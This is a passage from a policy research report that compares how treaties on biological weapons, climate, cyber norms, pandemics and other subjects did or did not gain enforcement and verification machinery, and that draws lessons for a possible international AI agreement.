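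The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, set out the reasons in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He argued mainly that inspectors would not catch anyone. Plants that make the ingredients of chemical weapons are fairly few and easy to recognise, because the materials are toxic and corrosive, but almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Governments would therefore declare an almost arbitrary selection, and inspectors would visit a random sample of it, mostly in countries with large biotechnology industries and little interest in such weapons. American officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give reliable answers.

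Mahley also thought that visits would endanger secrets. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of a company's market, and its layout can reveal why the company produces more cheaply than its rivals. A company that covered its equipment might protect itself but look guilty. The United States also had the largest declared programme for defence against biological weapons and did not want to expose its weak points. Mahley objected, too, that some governments wanted to use the protocol to abolish export controls, and that parts of the text would keep the Senate from ratifying it.

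Pearson and his co-authors, who strongly supported the protocol, replied that Mahley had compared it with perfect verification, when the fair comparison was with the convention alone, which provided for no visits. They expected a typical developed country to declare only tens of facilities, without revealing commercial secrets. Chemical companies had feared for their secrets before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, but routine inspections had not borne out that fear.

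They also accused the United States of inconsistency. In 1994 the United States had proposed a binding regime with on-site measures at short notice. During the talks it had pressed for countries to declare fewer defence facilities, and it now complained that the declarations would be incomplete.

In their reply, though, they concede a good deal about detection. They argue that the protocol was meant to build confidence and that the negotiators' mandate never included catching cheats. They estimate that random visits would have reached 90 of about 2,500 declared facilities each year, or 3.6 percent, so an average facility would have received one every 28 years. A government with a secret programme would have had more to fear from an investigation, but another state would first have needed grounds to request one. The protocol could have helped after an accident like the one in Sverdlovsk, but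 it would probably not have found a well-hidden laboratory that had no accidents.

The talks might have failed even without the American rejection. Countries could support the text as a basis for agreement without accepting it, and Mahley quoted demands from other delegations that the United States and its allies were unlikely to grant. Some American specialists therefore think the negotiations would have reached an impasse anyway.

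Mahley's distinction between chemistry and biology is also useful for AI. Training a frontier model currently takes a large data centre, which is more like a chemical plant than a small laboratory. His objection applies more directly to downloaded models, which people can run or modify in many places.

### Verification returns to the agenda

After 2001 the parties mostly limited themselves to discussion. In 2006 they created a support unit with three staff, and in 2022 they added a fourth post until 2027. The 2022 conference also set up a working group to consider how to strengthen the convention, including through verification and "possible legally-binding measures". The group can adopt its report only by consensus.

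The American position had shifted somewhat by then. In *U.S. Approach to the Working Group* (2023), the Biden administration repeated that routine inspections could not verify compliance, but it was willing to consider making the yearly declarations compulsory and developing procedures to investigate specific suspicions. This would have kept part of Tóth's proposal but dropped the random visits.

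The BWC working group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. It closed its December session without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed another working group to develop verification measures, and would not itself have introduced inspections. The new group would normally report to the review conference after next, which is due in 2032, sixty years after governments signed the convention.

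Talks continued in August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while most others broadly supported the draft. The United States, now under a different administration, raised questions about the words "legally-binding". Export controls are another obstacle. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some governments want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse a sale.

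By the end of the working group's penultimate session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But every paragraph remains provisional until delegates accept the whole report. Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that failure would send the parties back to "square one". UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session* lists the five remaining days as 7 to 11 December 2026.

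### Kyoto's binding targets

The climate regime got further because its members agreed on binding limits and a penalty for exceeding them. The 1992 framework convention only set industrial countries the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. In 1995 the parties decided to negotiate binding limits for those countries alone. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 to oppose any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

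Negotiators still adopted the Kyoto Protocol that December. It required industrial countries to cut their combined emissions to an average of about 5 percent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol entered into force in 2005 without the United States, then the largest emitter. Unlike the ozone treaty, it did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

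The parties gave the Kyoto Protocol a compliance committee with an enforcement branch. If a country exceeded its limit, the branch was to multiply the excess by 1.3 and subtract the result from the country's allowance for the next period. For example, a country that was allowed 100 units and emitted 110 would lose 10 × 1.3 = 13 units, which would reduce a next allowance of 95 to 82.

The extra 3 units work like interest on a loan of 10. Over five years, the rate is 1.3^(1/5) − 1, or about 5.4 percent a year. If cutting a unit costs the same in both periods, a government that discounts the future by more than 5.4 percent a year is better off delaying, even if it intends to make all the required cuts later.

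It had several ways to avoid paying:

- It could bargain for a larger allowance. Governments had not yet set the limits for the next period and had to agree to their own. If our country held out for 108 units instead of 95, it would still have 95 after the deduction.
- It could miss the next target too. If it emitted 110 units again with an allowance of 82, it would be 28 over and would owe 36.4 units in the third period. The debt would grow, but nobody could collect it.
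- It could refuse a new target or leave the protocol, after which there would be no allowance to reduce.

The penalty also had a legal weakness. The protocol required an amendment to make consequences for a breach binding, but the parties never adopted one and introduced the penalty by an ordinary decision.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but by 2010 they were more than 15 percent above it. The government announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw. Its environment minister said that staying in would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on emission credits from other countries. The withdrawal took effect a year later, two weeks before the protocol's first period ended, and Canada faced no penalty.

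Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the protocol but refused targets for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment with the new limits entered into force on 31 December 2020, the period's last day. Until then, there was no legally binding allowance to subtract anything from.

The enforcement branch had more success with reporting. In 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading because its system for measuring emissions was inadequate, and restored its rights some months later, once Greece had fixed the problem. The fix was cheap and Greece wanted its trading rights back, whereas Canada's target was expensive to meet and Canada did not want the rights that the branch could withhold.

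The countries that remained in the protocol met their first targets, some by buying credits. But emissions in the former Soviet bloc had fallen when its industry collapsed, before the protocol existed, and the 2008 financial crisis lowered emissions elsewhere. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence that the protocol required much beyond what they would have done anyway.

### Paris: retreat or wider participation

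Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government chooses its own target. It has a legal duty to submit a new target every five years and to report on its progress, but no legal duty to reach the target. A committee of experts can look into a failure to submit or report. The agreement requires the committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

One can read this as a retreat, because governments gave up binding limits and a formal penalty, and they have not always kept even the procedural duties that replaced them. Only about a dozen of 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline for submitting new targets. Most major emitters submitted theirs months later and faced no consequence under the agreement.

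The other reading is that Paris traded strictness for participation, which fits Barrett's argument about broad and shallow treaties. Countries with targets in Kyoto's second period produced at most about 15 percent of the world's emissions. Almost every state joined Paris, including China and India, which had no targets under Kyoto. Monitoring also covered more countries. Kyoto's detailed reporting and expert review applied mainly to industrial countries, while Paris requires reports from all members every two years, with some flexibility for poorer ones.

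The two readings are compatible. Because Kyoto's penalty could not be effective, countries lost little by abandoning it. Giving up binding targets was a larger concession, but the countries whose emissions were growing fastest had never accepted any.

The effect of the wider participation is hard to judge. Warming forecasts have fallen since 2015, partly because solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper, which would have happened to some extent without the agreement. The softer terms did not keep the United States in, though other large emitters stayed. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, when President Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention.

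Climate agreements therefore never gained effective penalties for breaches. Governments accepted measurement of their emissions and, for a time, rulings on their compliance, but a state could escape the consequences by leaving. Financial pressure has since begun to come from outside the treaties, with the European Union applying a carbon charge from 2026 to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods, whether or not the exporting country belongs to the Paris Agreement.

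### Eleven norms for cyberspace

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the UN on eleven voluntary norms for how states use computer networks. The norms include not damaging another country's critical infrastructure and not knowingly letting attackers operate from one's own territory. That December, the UN General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the norms. The same month, hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine. Britain and the United States later blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

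The next group of experts failed to agree on a report in 2017, largely because members disputed how the law on self-defence and countermeasures applies to cyberattacks. The General Assembly then set up two parallel groups, one proposed by the United States and the other by Russia. Both endorsed the eleven norms again in 2021. One was open to every UN member, which gave the norms much broader support, but they remained voluntary.

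In July 2025 governments agreed to replace the temporary groups with a permanent Global Mechanism, which was due to begin work in 2026. It provides regular meetings, working groups on particular topics and a review every five years. Decisions require consensus. The mechanism cannot investigate an attack, decide who was responsible or penalise anyone.

The commitments became firmer, but governments stopped short of accepting a legal duty or independent monitoring. Russia and several partners have called for a treaty, and their outline stresses sovereignty and non-interference. The United States and most European governments reply that international law already applies online, and they fear that a new treaty would help governments justify censorship. Neither side has wanted both binding rules and an independent body that could apply them to its own operations.

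The technology makes such a body difficult to design. Attackers route their operations through other people's computers, and investigators often rely on secret intelligence to identify them. A government that publishes its evidence may reveal how it got it, but if it withholds the evidence, others have to trust its claim without being able to verify it. Large states also use the same techniques for spying and have no intention of stopping.

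Some governments respond to attacks on their own. In 2020 the European Union imposed sanctions on Russian, Chinese and North Korean individuals and organisations over cyberattacks. The norms give victims a common standard to cite, but each government decides for itself whether someone has broken them. The UN convention on cybercrime, adopted in December 2024, creates binding duties to cooperate against criminals but does not limit operations by states.

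### A pandemic treaty waiting for its annex

In December 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to negotiate an agreement on future pandemics. They adopted it in May 2025. In the committee vote, 124 countries were in favour, none were against and 11 abstained. The United States was leaving the WHO and took no part. The agreement covers areas including disease surveillance, health systems and supply chains, and it explicitly gives the WHO no power to order countries to impose lockdowns or vaccine mandates.

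Governments left the most difficult bargain to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return they would get a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. Under the main text, participating manufacturers should make 20 percent of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The annex has to settle how companies would take on this obligation and what they would get in return.

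According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to have anonymous access to pathogens' genetic sequences. If nobody knows which company used a sequence, nobody can ask that company for vaccines. The alternative is to make users sign enforceable contracts with the WHO before they get access. So even at this early stage, the dispute is about whether the promise to share benefits would be enforceable.

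The Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals also postponed difficult questions, but it operated for years without a compliance committee. The Pandemic Agreement cannot even open for signature until governments adopt the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications. This protects countries from committing to share pathogens and then losing their leverage over vaccines, but it also allows the dispute over one annex to hold up everything else.

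Governments missed their May 2026 target. In a statement reprinted in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), the WHO said its Assembly would consider extending the talks to May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026. The seventh round, in July 2026, again ended without agreement, and negotiators scheduled an eighth for 14–18 September.

David Manheim, a researcher who followed the negotiations closely, blames the lack of a shared goal. Governments wanted a treaty but had not agreed on what it should accomplish. Some cared most about fair access to vaccines, others about supply chains, animal health or money for poorer health systems. He thinks the result was a collection of loosely related proposals with hardly any real commitments. He contrasts this with nuclear arms control, where the aim of avoiding nuclear war gave governments a reason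 to keep working out rules for decades. He argues that governments could start negotiating on AI before they know the technical details, if they agree on which catastrophe they want to prevent.

His diagnosis explains why the main text is so broad better than it explains the deadlock over the annex. Governments know quite well what they want in the annex but disagree about who should give up what, and Fearon expects that kind of bargaining to drag on.

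A shared goal is not enough either. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed since 1972 that nobody should have such weapons, but they still have no inspectors. Manheim mentions that the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed eliminating nuclear weapons in 1946, and that their disagreement over how to do so delayed any nonproliferation agreement for decades.

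## Comparisons across many agreements and the conditions they point to

Researchers compare dozens or hundreds of agreements to find out how common enforcement is and whether it usually improves results. Most of their work covers binding treaties already in force, so it applies only indirectly to a text like the Call for Control.

### How often treaties provide for enforcement

Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, studied a random sample of the treaties that governments register with the United Nations. Her opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, describes 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. One set of coders recorded each agreement's provisions. Another set judged the underlying problem, for example how much a party could gain by cheating. Using separate coders reduced the risk that they would infer the problem from the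 provisions.

Just over half of the agreements provide for monitoring, and about half for settling disputes. Dispute provisions appear in fewer than a third of environmental agreements and in about twice that share of human rights agreements. Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements contain formal punishments, but far fewer environmental and security agreements do. Governments seldom create a new body for these jobs. When they provide for punishment, they usually delegate it to an existing organisation.

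Koremenos also found that formal punishments usually appear where parties have a reason to cheat. An agreement on technical standards rarely needs them, because a country gains nothing by using a standard that nobody else uses. She argues that parties facing a prisoner's dilemma won't comply without a suitable provision for disputes or punishment, and often won't even ratify. Her data support the enforcement school's account of how governments design treaties, but don't show whether the provisions work.

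Coding an agreement's text can also miss enforcement that exists in practice. Koremenos (2011) asks why the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no punishment provisions when the coffee agreements of the 1960s had detailed ones. She argues that negotiators sometimes leave punishment out on purpose. A coder would record the treaty as having no punishments, although North Korea and Iran both came under UN sanctions.

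A more serious limit for our question is that the sample contains only agreements that entered into force, so it leaves out declarations and failed negotiations. We also can't use it to tell how often a weak text later becomes stronger.

### Whether enforced treaties work better

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) examines whether treaties achieve their aims. The researchers screened about 24,000 records, found 224 quantitative studies of treaties with more than two parties, and combined the results of the 82 better ones.

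Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, add that some treaties may have done harm. For example, the studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, and the GATT trade agreement with less.

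The team compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. They used "enforcement" to mean consequences such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Only enforcement was associated with better results. One of the researchers told the magazine Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

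Reciprocity may explain the difference. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts trade, where members exchange concessions, with human rights, where they do not. A country can respond to an illegal tariff with a tariff of its own, but it gains nothing by responding to torture abroad with mistreatment of its own citizens. Trade treaties therefore need special penalties less than human rights treaties do.

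The finding on enforcement is one of the best pieces of evidence for the enforcement school, and the team did not stumble on it by trying many comparisons. Their published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed enforcement mechanisms among the subgroups to compare. But the finding has several weaknesses:

- The team compared different treaties, not the same treaty before and after it gained enforcement. Treaties with sanctions may differ from the rest in other ways.
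- To combine outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how much good it does. An effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.005 gives Z = 4, while an effect of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.4 gives only 1.25.
- A pooled result near zero can hide successes. The ozone treaty and a treaty that nobody follows would both count as environmental agreements.

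Poirier and Hoffman also report that studies found larger effects when they measured from signature than from ratification or entry into force. They suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the later legal steps do. That would support the management school and give some hope for declarations. But a government may also sign once it has already decided to change its policy, in which case the measured effect would include changes that would have happened anyway.

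Treaties from smaller forums did better too, possibly because negotiators weaken a text when they need to satisfy more governments. Smaller groups may also agree more to begin with.

### Ratification without enforcement

Human rights treaties are the closest thing to a large experiment in binding promises with little enforcement. Most states have joined them, and most of their oversight bodies can only review reports and make recommendations.

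Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. After she controlled for differences such as wealth and democracy, countries that had ratified treaties did not generally behave better than those that had not, and in several comparisons they behaved worse. She suggested that governments gain credit for joining and, because monitoring is weak, face less pressure to change.

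Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, found a similar result for 153 governments between 1976 and 1999. Ratification did not reduce repression and was sometimes followed by more of it. But countries with more links to international non-governmental organisations had better records, so Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui concluded that treaties can help indirectly by giving activists a standard to cite.

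Simmons (2009) applied that idea within countries in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*. She argued that a ratified treaty can put an issue on the national agenda, support lawsuits and encourage people to organise. She found the clearest improvements in rights in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. People in stable democracies often had these rights already, while people in stable dictatorships had little chance to use the treaty. On this account, domestic courts and campaigners can partly substitute for an international enforcement body.

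Researchers also dispute the measurements. They usually score repression from the yearly reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that the people who write these reports have become better informed and stricter, so a country that tortured fewer people could keep the same score. When he corrected for this, he found that respect for human rights had improved over time and that ratifying the torture convention was associated with better behaviour.

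The early claim that unenforced treaties make matters worse is therefore doubtful. The later studies do not show that ratification is enough by itself, since the benefits Simmons found depended on people who could use the treaty in their own countries.

### Why enforcement is hard to evaluate

Governments choose which agreements to enforce, and this choice can distort comparisons between enforced and unenforced agreements in either direction. Governments may accept enforcement where they already expect to comply, which makes it look more effective than it is. Or they may add it where cheating is most tempting, so that enforced agreements have more breaches and enforcement looks useless.

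Suppose there are 50 easy treaties and 50 hard ones. Enforcement raises compliance from 90 to 95 percent in the easy treaties and from 40 to 60 percent in the hard ones. If every treaty gained enforcement, the average improvement would be 12.5 percentage points. A researcher who simply compares enforced treaties with the rest would find something else:

| Treaties that have enforcement | Average compliance with enforcement | Average compliance without it | Apparent effect |
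|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hard, 10 easy | 67% | 80% | −13 points |
| 10 hard, 40 easy | 88% | 50% | +38 points |

In the first row, enforcement helps in every treaty but appears to do harm. In the second, its benefit appears three times as large as it is.

Whether a simple comparison underestimates or overestimates the effect of enforcement provisions probably depends on how states accept them. Koremenos's results suggest that when the provisions are part of the main treaty, governments include punishments where states have an incentive to cheat. The comparison would then underestimate the punishments' effect. It would overestimate the effect of optional provisions, such as the prison visits under the torture protocol, because the states with the least to fear are the most likely to accept them.

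Statisticians can try to correct for this, but they don't always agree on how. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied governments that had accepted a duty under International Monetary Fund rules not to restrict payments for trade and similar transactions. These governments did restrict payments less.

Von Stein (2005) replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that the fund encouraged governments to accept the duty once they were ready to comply. When she modelled governments' decision to accept, most of the apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then matched governments that had accepted the duty with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect.

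A study of air pollution shows how large the distortion can be. In the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, a group of European countries and Canada promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 percent, and they made large cuts. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, accounted for which countries had chosen to join and found no discernible effect of the protocol itself, which suggests that the members would have made the cuts anyway.

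### Whether broad and shallow regimes deepen

These studies compare treaties with and without enforcement, but for a declaration the question is whether enforcement can be added later. Some scholars recommend starting with as many states as possible, soft duties and no penalties. They expect regular talks and shared information to gradually change what governments want, until those governments accept stricter rules. George Downs and his colleagues call this the transformational model.

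Its supporters go further than the management school: they think enforcement does harm, because it discourages states from joining and makes members treat one another as opponents.

In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) tested both schools on environmental agreements. He first compared the depth of each agreement with the extent of its enforcement and found a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. Depth and enforcement therefore share a little over half of their variation (0.74 squared is 0.55). If the comparison covered about 21 agreements, the number in his test of the transformational model, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.45 to 0.89. The link is unlikely to be due to chance, but its strength is uncertain.

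The management school has trouble explaining why governments would put penalties mainly in the agreements that require the most of them. But we cannot tell from the correlation whether governments added penalties because they had made demanding promises, or made demanding promises only because penalties were available.

Downs also observed that the European Union and the world trade system strengthened their enforcement as cooperation deepened. He attributed this partly to efficiency. Members who disagree about whether a breach occurred may each retaliate differently. A shared court or panel can establish the facts and match the penalty to the offence. A formal procedure for catching foreign competitors who cheat also helps a government reassure its own companies.

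The main test of the transformational model was whether soft beginnings reliably led to deeper cooperation. Downs examined data on 21 environmental agreements and concluded that they did not. He also found that enforcement was less of a barrier to expansion than its critics claimed. In his case examples, changes in relative prices mattered more than talks and shared information, which fits the history of the ozone regime.

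In *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design*, Downs, Danish and Barsoom (2000) tested whether environmental regimes that started with broad membership and modest duties, as the model advises, became deeper than others. They found little sign that this design gave a regime an advantage. Their results instead favoured starting with a smaller group willing to accept real obligations and admitting others later.

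In an earlier model, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom explain why the order of entry can matter. In a simplified version, five states want emission cuts of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, and they choose the first limit by majority vote. If all five vote at once, the middle preference wins and the limit is 30 percent. If only the three most ambitious states start the regime, the limit is 40 percent, because that is their middle preference.

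Suppose the other two join later and changing the limit takes a two-thirds majority. Three of the five members now want a weaker limit, but they have only 60 percent of the votes, so the limit stays at 40. The regime ends up with the same members as before and a stricter rule. This works only if the reluctant states have a reason to join on those terms.

### Replies to the test

The most important objection is that governments may choose broad, shallow agreements because the problem is hard and the states that matter would refuse anything stricter. Such agreements would then deepen slowly even if their design were the best available. A fair test would compare them with what small, strict agreements would have achieved on the same problems, which nobody can observe.

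Another difficulty is that many of the environmental agreements were young in the 1990s. Downs expected enforcement to matter more thirty years later, because new regimes tend to begin with principles and forums that members have little reason to violate. In the almost thirty years since, environmental regimes, including the Rotterdam Convention and the Paris Agreement, have gained more procedures for reviewing compliance, but penalties have not grown much.

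European air pollution is a better case for the transformational model. The 1979 convention brought together most of Europe, the Soviet Union and North America but contained hardly any specific duties. The regime became harder as governments added protocols with binding limits on several pollutants and, in 1997, created a committee to review compliance. But the study of the 1985 sulphur protocol suggests that at least one of these steps recorded decisions that governments had already made for their own reasons.

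Other researchers doubt that governments have to choose between many members and strict rules. Bernauer and colleagues examined more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013). Fewer countries joined treaties with very specific duties. Monitoring and enforcement provisions did not deter countries in the same way, and offers of assistance attracted them. The enforcement provisions may have been too weak to deter anyone, but the result counts against the claim that a regime must begin without enforcement.

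The working paper *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* comes closest to a large-scale test of hardening. It covers 647 environmental agreements from 1945 to 2015 and identifies 28 types of provision that restrict trade and 20 that encourage it. Agreements with more trade restrictions later had more amendments and more new members.

The paper offers two explanations. Trade restrictions can create companies that profit from stricter rules and lobby for them, as producers of CFC substitutes did. They also hurt companies in countries that don't join the agreement. For example, the members of the Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member countries. Shipowners pressed their governments to join, and Belize, Honduras, Panama and several others reformed their fisheries and joined.

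The trade results support the idea of a strict core with leverage over outsiders. But an amendment doesn't necessarily make an agreement stricter or easier to enforce. The whaling convention has had 70 amendments, yet Abbott and colleagues report that the regime's legal hardness barely changed. The trade results may also reflect selection, since negotiators may include trade restrictions in the agreements they care about most.

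A 2023 study by Laurens and colleagues, mentioned in the same paper, found more amendments in agreements that have a joint decision-making body and an amendment procedure. These features let governments revise a treaty but don't give them a reason to. Governments have never amended the 1973 agreement on polar bears, although the Arctic has changed a great deal since then.

Downs's conclusion holds in a narrower form. Agreements that start soft do not reliably lead to deep cooperation, and a small group that can pressure outsiders probably has better prospects. But his comparison does not show that governments should refuse a soft agreement when it is the only one they can get.

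### When non-binding norms do better

Comparative case studies are more favorable to soft agreements. In *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments*, a collection of fourteen studies from a project they directed, Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff (1998) found that governments usually complied with binding commitments because they promised only what they were confident of delivering. When governments were unsure what they could achieve, they were often willing to set more ambitious goals in a non-binding text.

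North Sea pollution is their clearest example. The commissions under the binding conventions of the 1970s moved slowly because members had to agree on each rule. In 1987, ministers from North Sea countries promised in a non-binding declaration to halve discharges of nutrients and many dangerous substances by 1995. Within five years, governments had adopted a stronger regional convention and the European Community had passed binding laws on waste water and nitrates.

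Most of the countries roughly met the target for phosphorus, which they could largely remove at sewage plants and from detergents. They missed the nitrogen target because much of the nitrogen came from farms.

Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, compared the North Sea, European air pollution and international fisheries. They concluded that soft institutions are better at setting ambitious norms, partly because ministers attend and a few reluctant states find it harder to hold back the rest. Hard institutions are better at putting the norms into practice, because they can verify and review more intrusively. The best results came when governments used both.

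The North Sea declaration therefore hardened much faster than most of the agreements in the case histories. But the countries were rich neighbours with similar governments. Most belonged to the European Community, which already had courts and the power to make law, so they did not have to build enforcement from nothing. Fourteen or even three detailed cases can show how an agreement hardens, but researchers often choose cases because something interesting happened in them.

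A less encouraging example is the voluntary code that members of the World Health Organization adopted in 2010 to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers whom poorer countries need. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews in four high-income countries, eleven months and four years after adoption. Both times, most interviewees said the code had not significantly changed policy. Interviews can miss indirect effects, but no ministers kept returning to the code and no legal system was ready to take it over.

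### Conditions in twelve cases

The case histories allow a rougher comparison that includes both successes and failures. The table gives the years from the first text to the adoption of enforcement machinery, meaning a substantial new procedure for verifying or judging compliance. "Few decisive states" means that a handful of governments could largely settle the matter. A triggering event is a sudden discovery, incident or change of leadership. The table leaves out the pandemic agreement, adopted in 2025, because it is too recent to call a success or a failure.

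| First text | Years to machinery | Shared goal | Few decisive states | Workable verification | Affordable compliance | Leverage over outsiders | Triggering event | Built-in revision route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1985 | 5 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Torture, 1975 | 9 (27 for prison visits) | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | 11 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
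| Limit on nuclear tests, 1974 | 16 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | No |
| Nuclear safeguards, 1968 | 29 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Hazardous chemicals, 1989 | 30 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Trade, 1947 | 47 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Poison gas, 1925 | 68 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Climate, 1992 | 13, then lost | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
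| Cyber norms, 2015 | None after 11 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Complete test ban, 1996 | Monitoring only, after 30 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | None after 54 | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |

Affordable compliance separates the two groups best. Seven of the eight agreements that gained lasting machinery have a "yes" in that column, and none of the other four does. The number of decisive states is the next best, with a "yes" for five of the eight and none of the four. Verification separates the groups less well, because it was at least partly workable for all eight successes but also for the climate regime and the complete test ban.

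Other conditions differ much less between the successes and the failures. A triggering event occurred in three of the four failures and in five of the eight successes. Revision routes were about equally common in both groups. A shared goal was somewhat more common among the successes, but the biological weapons treaty had one and still has no inspectors.

The main obstacles also differed between failures, and included the cost of emission cuts, the test ban's entry-into-force rule and the difficulty of verifying a ban on biological weapons. Doing well on one condition therefore did not make up for a serious failure on another.

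Wasil and colleagues compared five security arrangements and concluded that verification will probably be necessary for any international AI agreement. The table is consistent with that, but verification does not protect an agreement once a major party loses interest. The American and Russian treaties on strategic nuclear weapons allowed each country to inspect sites in the other, and the first treaty also placed permanent inspectors at certain missile factories. But Russia stopped inspections under the latest treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023.

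Affordability is partly political, because some people within a country have to pay even when the country as a whole would benefit. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026) reviews the research in twenty-one journals. It reports that the research has shifted from treating climate policy as a problem of cooperation between states to treating it as a conflict over who wins and loses. It also identifies credible commitment as a lasting problem, since governments can promise emissions cuts far in the future and leave their successors to make them.

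The two successes with the least favorable conditions, the agreements on torture and hazardous chemicals, had the support of active campaigners. Steven Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen list such support as one of three conditions for an effective health treaty, along with incentives that suit the parties and institutions that promote compliance. Campaigners may have made up for other disadvantages. But both agreements also ended up with rather weak enforcement machinery, so simply counting them as successes overstates what they achieved.

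### How long the machinery took

The eight successes took a median of about 23 years to go from first text to enforcement machinery, or 28 years if prison visits count as the machinery against torture. These figures exclude agreements that still have no such machinery, so they make the process look faster than it is.

Most of this time passed before governments negotiated seriously about the machinery. Those negotiations took less than three years for the Stockholm Document and about four for the protocol on nuclear tests, counting from when the two leaders agreed to settle verification first. They took about three years for ozone, six for nuclear safeguards, seven for the torture convention, eight for trade and nine for chemical weapons. The exact starting dates are debatable. Hazardous chemicals were the exception, with fifteen years of discussion under a consensus rule.

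Even after governments agree on a law, it may take years to apply. The World Health Organization's members adopted a framework convention on tobacco in 2003. According to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, they added a protocol against illegal trade in 2012, and it entered into force only in 2018.

The cases therefore show no typical waiting period that could be applied to AI. They suggest that governments can build enforcement machinery within a decade once the main obstacle is gone. When that happens depends on events such as a change of leadership, a cheaper substitute or a better way to detect cheating.

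### How little twelve cases can prove

If someone assigned the seven "yes" entries for affordable compliance at random among the twelve cases, the chance that all seven would fall on the eight successes is 8 in 792, or about 1 percent. But the table has seven conditions, and if each had the same chance of matching by luck, at least one would do so about 7 percent of the time. The match is therefore weaker evidence for affordable compliance than the 1 percent figure suggests.

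The result also depends on a few judgments. Changing the rating of one success from "yes" to "partly" would raise the 1 percent to 3 percent, and changing two would raise it to 7 percent. The ozone rating could easily change, since an observer in 1986, before good substitutes for CFCs were on the market, might have called compliance expensive. Compliance looks affordable now partly because we know that governments complied.

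These calculations treat the cases as independent and randomly chosen, but they are neither. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power helped produce three of the successes, and all twelve cases are well known because something notable happened to them. A better test would start with every declaration and framework convention from a given period. Coders would record the conditions from documents of the time, without knowing what became of each agreement, and then count how many gained enforcement.

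## The record of AI declarations between governments

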